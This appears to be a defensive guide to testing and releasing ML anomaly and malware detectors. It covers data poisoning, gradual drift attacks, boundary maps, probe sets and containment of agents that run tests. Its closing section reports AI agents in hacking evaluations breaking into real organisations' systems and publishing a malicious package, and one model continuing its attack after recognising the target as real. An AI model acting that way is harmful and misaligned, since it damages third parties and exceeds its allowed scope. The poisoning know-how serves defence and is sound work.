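| Candidate | Version 31, threshold 1.00, model hash 7f3a… |
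| Training data | Snapshot 31, 1,000 inputs, data hash c915… |
| Comparison versions | Version 1 (frozen reference), version 30 (deployed) |
| Test inputs found in training data | 0 (limit 0) |
| Altered attacks accepted | 0 of 300 (limit 0) |
| Crossing on the path to the target | 1.06 |
| Displacement from version 1 | 0.06 (limit 0.05) |
| Displacement from version 30 | 0.02 (limit 0.03) |
| Decision | Hold version 31, keep version 30 in service, investigate |
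| Decided by | Name, date and time |

A second part lists every probe with its scores and verdicts. Five of them might look like this:

| Probe | Position | Version 1 | Version 30 | Version 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-03, known attack | (1.5, 0) | 1.500, flagged | 1.460, flagged | 1.440, flagged |
| E-118, altered attack | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.237, flagged | 1.198, flagged | 1.179, flagged |
| B-14, boundary probe | (1.05, 0) | 1.050, flagged | 1.010, flagged | 0.990, accepted |
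| B-15, boundary probe | (0.95, 0) | 0.950, accepted | 0.910, accepted | 0.890, accepted |
| B-32, boundary probe | (−0.95, 0) | 0.950, accepted | 0.990, accepted | 1.010, flagged |

The candidate still flags every attack, and its shift since version 30 is within the limit. Only its displacement from version 1 is too large. The verdicts on B-14 and B-32 changed in opposite directions, so the accepted region has probably moved rather than grown. Investigators can use the data hash to confirm that they have the exact 1,000 inputs behind the shift.

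### Release, hold or roll back

The team releases a candidate if every result is within its limit. If the candidate fails but the deployed version still passes, the team holds the candidate. If the deployed version is compromised, for example because suspect data entered training three versions ago, the team rolls back to a version trained before that data was added.

A rollback has to restore the data along with the model. Suppose 100 of the example detector's 1,000 stored inputs are poison, at an average position of 1.05 towards the target, and the operator resets the mean to zero but leaves the stored inputs in place. As each poisoned input drops out of memory, the update rule subtracts its contribution from a mean that no longer includes it. If legitimate inputs average zero and the detector accepts them all, the mean will be −0.105 after the next 1,000 inputs, which is as far from zero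 as the poison had pushed it, but in the opposite direction. If the software instead recalculates the mean from the stored inputs, the poisoned mean returns immediately.

Holding a candidate has a cost too, because the old version falls further behind the traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues define the value of replacing the old detector over the next H periods as

V = w₁(A′₁ − A₁) + … + w_H(A′_H − A_H)

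Here A′ₖ is the new detector's balanced accuracy in period k, Aₖ is the old one's, and the weights w sum to 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign traffic accepted. The team cannot observe V when it makes the decision, so it must estimate from present data whether V is positive.

One set of experiments suggests that a final accuracy check is useful mainly when the candidate detector is at a disadvantage. Releasing only candidates that beat the old detector on a labelled sample helped when the candidates had less training data than the old detector, but brought no detectable average benefit when they had equal amounts. On three collections of network traffic, raising a candidate's training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class improved balanced accuracy under gradual drift by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 percentage points, mostly through fewer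 false alarms. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always releasing the new version never did worse overall than never updating.

An operator whose candidate models are well built therefore shouldn't expect a release check to raise average accuracy. The stronger reason to run the check is that average accuracy can improve while resistance to a particular attack gets worse, as McFadden and colleagues found with their monthly updates. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied drift, and their replays do not show how often a poisoned candidate would pass. A sensible rule is to release a candidate quickly when accuracy changes only slightly, but to hold it if the boundary shifts excessively or a known attack starts working again.

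### Stable, rotating and withheld probes

A team needs a fixed set of probes to compare versions of the detector, different probes to find new weaknesses, and some probes that nobody has used to adjust the detector.

| Set | Contents | When it changes | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Boundary probes on stored paths and attacks that once succeeded | When the team renews its reference | Testers and investigators |
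| Rotating | New techniques, freshly optimised attacks and extra paths | Every cycle | Testers, and developers if a probe fails |
| Withheld | Attacks from sources and techniques absent from the other sets | After results reveal its contents | One custodian; others see only a pass or fail |

A newly discovered attack starts in the rotating set. Once the team has fixed the weakness, the attack moves to the stable set as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new deployment pass the full set of such tests. That is strict for a detector, because one newly missed sample out of thousands could block an update that catches far more attacks overall. MITRE's looser advice is to turn a confirmed failure into a regression test, a monitoring requirement or a condition of release "where appropriate". A team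 could require a perfect result on attacks that would do serious damage and set a small tolerance for the rest.

The withheld set loses its value if the team keeps trying candidates until one passes. Suppose the set contains 60 independent attacks, and each candidate misses 5% of attacks of that kind. A candidate flags all 60 with probability

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If the team tries 20 such candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 61%, even though none is better than the others. The team should therefore limit how often it uses the withheld set and record every attempt, including failures.

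New probes also need checking before being added to a set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for AI models that handle text and images, recommends removing duplicates, looking for overlap with training data, and measuring how well each item separates strong models from weak ones.

A detector's design can make possible tests that need no reference version. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, an Android malware detector that converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value at each position. It then calculates a malware score that never falls when any of these values rises. Adding harmless material to an app therefore cannot lower its score, and none of the five types of attack tested, all of which add material, evaded the detector. A tester can add code to a flagged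 app and check whether its score falls, which would reveal a fault in the software. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or obscure code, so rotating tests of such a detector should concentrate on those.

### Keeping test inputs out of training

Test traffic can poison the detector it is meant to protect. If 50 accepted probes at an average distance of 0.95 towards the target enter the example detector's memory, they move its mean by almost 0.05. That shift nearly uses up the tolerance in the example record, with no attacker involved.

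Malware samples can spread beyond the test. In one case in ATLAS, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one file, and the variants had reached VirusTotal. Some could not run but still received the same family label. A red team that uploaded its own altered files could cause the same problem for any developer who trains on the platform's data.

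The team should tag its test inputs so it can find them later, and keep the tags in a separate log that the detector can't read. The log should list each input's hash, sending time and account. If every test attack instead carried the same header, a classifier trained on those attacks could learn to flag the header. It would then do well in tests without getting better at detecting real attacks. If the samples entered training with benign labels, the header could become a backdoor.

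Storing test samples separately from training data prevents accidental copying between them. The training system should have no permission to read the test samples, and testers should have no permission to write to the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint advice with five agencies from the US, the UK and New Zealand, recommends keeping training, development and evaluation data free of overlap. It also recommends a signed database that lets users add entries but not secretly change old ones. If the database fails its certificate check when training begins, the operator should stop the training and audit the data.

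Before each training run, an exclusion check searches the training data for anything in the test log. Comparing file hashes would miss even slightly altered copies. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues assigned separate rows of their datasets to training, evaluation and probes, but an audit found identical feature vectors in more than one role. They repeated their two central experiments with each distinct vector confined to a single role. The main effect of training data size remained, but some claims about particular update rules became weaker.

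Different inputs are likely to have identical feature vectors when a detector's features leave out much of each input. In the dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, a standard list of 10,000 features covered a median of 28% of an app's feature strings in the training year. Two apps that differ only in the remaining strings have the same vector. The exclusion check should therefore compare feature vectors, and it should also look for close variants of test inputs. If a common legitimate input has the same vector as a probe, the team should replace the probe instead of deleting useful training data.

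As a final safeguard, the team can compare the number of inputs testers sent through the live system with the number the filter found. If testers sent 340 and the filter found only 338, the team should locate the other two before training starts.

### Training on detected attacks

Abstractions Lab, which develops intrusion-detection software, advises operators in *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* to inject simulated attacks and add the ones the detector catches to the training data as labelled anomalies. The lab compares this to vaccination.

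McFadden and colleagues showed that the advice has merit for classifiers when they made monthly updates with newly altered malware. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes the general problem of adapting a deployed model quickly when someone publishes a new type of attack, without losing its resistance to older attacks. Each update therefore needs to be tested against the old attacks as well as the new one.

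Once developers have trained the detector on test attacks, the team needs fresh samples for evaluation. Suppose testers have used a new technique to make variants of 60 malicious programs. They could give the developers the variants of 40 programs and keep all variants of the other 20 for testing. Dividing the files at random would put near copies of the same program in both sets. The testers should also re-optimise the attack against the retrained detector.

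Herzog and colleagues tested detectors over 30 months of retraining on clean data, and separately with altered malware feeding back into the retraining. A team that reports only results from the second kind of test cannot tell how the detector would perform if the attack were absent from its training data.

The advice does not suit every anomaly detector. The example detector does not use "anomaly" labels, so adding a detected attack to its memory would only pull the mean towards the attack. Its operator can use such attacks to choose the threshold, but then needs other attacks to evaluate that choice.

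### How often to test

A detector that changes only when its operator retrains it needs a full test before each release. Between releases, checking the hashes of the model, threshold and preprocessing code is usually enough. The detector needs another test if any hash changes or if a newly published attack might work against it.

For a detector that learns continuously, the amount of new data matters more than the date. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the inputs that the example detector accepts, and legitimate inputs average to the original mean. During the first 1,000 inputs, the expected shift after i inputs is

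D = (1 + v/n)^i − 1

With n = 1,000 and a share of 10%, D reaches 0.05 after 488 inputs. To keep the expected shift between tests below 0.05, a system that accepts 5,000 inputs a day would need about ten tests a day, and one that accepts 50 would need a test about every ten days. Weekly testing would be far too infrequent for the first system and slightly more frequent than necessary for the second.

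The cost of late detection also matters. If each test costs k, harmful changes happen at random at a rate of λ per day, and each day of delay costs c, then testing every T days costs on average

k/T + λcT/2

per day. The first term is the cost of testing. The second reflects an average delay of half an interval. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k / (λc))

If a test costs £200, harmful changes occur twice a year and each day of delay loses £5,000, the best interval between tests is about 3.8 days. If the daily loss were £50, it would be about 38 days. The formula assumes that a test catches every harmful change, and the rate λ is usually a guess, but the formula still shows how strongly the interval should depend on what the detector protects. The team can use the shorter of the intervals based on data volume and cost, and adjust its alarm limits for the number of tests.

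### Access and independence

Because a boundary map can help attackers, few people should be able to see it. MITRE recommends restricting access to stored models and training data, and a team can apply the same rule to the map. MITRE also recommends giving outsiders less precise scores and limiting their queries, but warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. An attacker who stole a path from the map would need few requests to bisect it.

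Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a detector's boundary map without stealing it. In a 2019 case recorded in ATLAS, researchers at Silent Break Security built an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get malicious messages past the real one. A leaked boundary map would have saved them much of that work.

Developers rarely need the whole map to correct a weakness. They need the failed input, the detector version it got past and perhaps the nearest boundary crossing. The custodian can keep the remaining probes and log every request to see them. Abstractions Lab recommends separate permissions for monitoring, configuring and training a detector, so that an attacker who steals one account cannot do all three. This separation also stops developers from changing the tests their own models must pass.

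Testers should be able to report a failure without the developers' approval. Someone other than the person who trained the candidate detector should choose the withheld attacks and sign off on its release, but testers don't have to come from another company.

A single team may lack some of the necessary skills. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led exercises against AI sabotage, observes that traditional security testers are good at breaking into systems but often lack expertise in attacks on machine learning. Machine-learning specialists may not know how skilled state intruders operate. The proposed programme runs separate exercises for the two groups, which makes staffing easier but could miss attacks that combine their skills. To help find such attacks, the machine-learning testers could start their exercise with the access the security testers obtained, such as write access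 to stored training data. ATLAS also lists an exercise in which Microsoft's AI Red Team combined both kinds of attack against an internal Azure service.

### Testing the whole alert pipeline

A flagged attack can still succeed if nobody acts on the alert. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks, the alert system forwards 90% of those alerts, and analysts correctly escalate 80% of what they receive. If these rates are independent, the organisation responds to

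0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68%

of attacks. Raising the detector's rate to 99% would add only about 3 percentage points, while forwarding every alert would add almost 8.

Testers can measure the whole process by sending a harmless imitation of an attack through the live system and recording when the detector flags it, when an analyst opens the alert and what the analyst does. Analysts should not know which alerts are tests, but a supervisor needs a way to identify them before anyone shuts down a real service in response. MITRE likewise recommends testing the complete system, including user interfaces and human decisions.

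The release process needs its own test. A team can copy the example detector, shift the copy's mean by 0.1 towards a target, and submit it as an ordinary candidate. If the system releases the copy, the fault may be a misread limit, a missing probe or an alert sent to an abandoned mailbox.

### Official guidance

The official documents cover different parts of this work.

| Source | What it provides |
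|---|---|
| NIST | Voluntary guidance that defines and classifies attacks and describes ways to reduce them |
| MITRE | Recurring red-team exercises with an agreed scope, tests of the complete system, data histories, file checksums and monitoring for drift |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies | Trusted data sources, hashes and signatures, data cleaning before every training run and validation whenever new data enter a model |

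NIST's documents give a team terms and a classification for describing attacks consistently, but they are the least like a test procedure, so the team has to plan its own tests. According to the abstract of the November 2026 draft by Hamin and four co-authors, the terms and classification are meant to inform other standards and future practice guides.

MITRE gives the most useful advice for organising tests. It recommends repeating them when the system, its use or the threats against it change. This fits a schedule based on retraining better than an annual one.

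The joint data-security advice is the most detailed about protecting training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, encourages organisations including defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice. The agencies write that slow changes more likely indicate drift and abrupt ones an attack, but the Boiling Frog attack is deliberately slow, and a legitimate change can be abrupt, such as when an office adopts new software overnight. A team that followed this cue alone would dismiss the gradual poisoning that a frozen reference is meant to reveal.

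MITRE says only that drift may indicate poisoning and doesn't distinguish fast drift from slow. Abstractions Lab recommends freezing updates when drift looks unusual and requiring an analyst to approve large changes. One of its suggested alarms triggers when drift is faster than in the past, and another when important features change by more than 20%. But a patient attacker could stay below both thresholds if the team used only a rolling reference.

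### Containing AI agents that run tests

AI agents can try many variations of an attack without waiting for a person, so a mistake in their test environment can quickly lead to damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how versions of its AI model Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations during simulated hacking exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

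In July 2026, Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after its written reasoning had identified the system as real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few for a fair comparison, but they show that a team cannot rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test environment.

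Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs would have helped expose the problem sooner. It also thought clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the internet access. MITRE recommends limiting an agent's network access and rebuilding its container or virtual machine from a clean image before each run.

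During a test, the network should block every connection from the agent except the one to the frozen copy of the detector. Before the agent starts, a tester should check the block by trying to reach an outside address from the same environment. A separate monitor should stop the run if the agent tries to connect elsewhere. These limits also protect the training data, which an agent with open internet access could contaminate by uploading its altered malware to VirusTotal.
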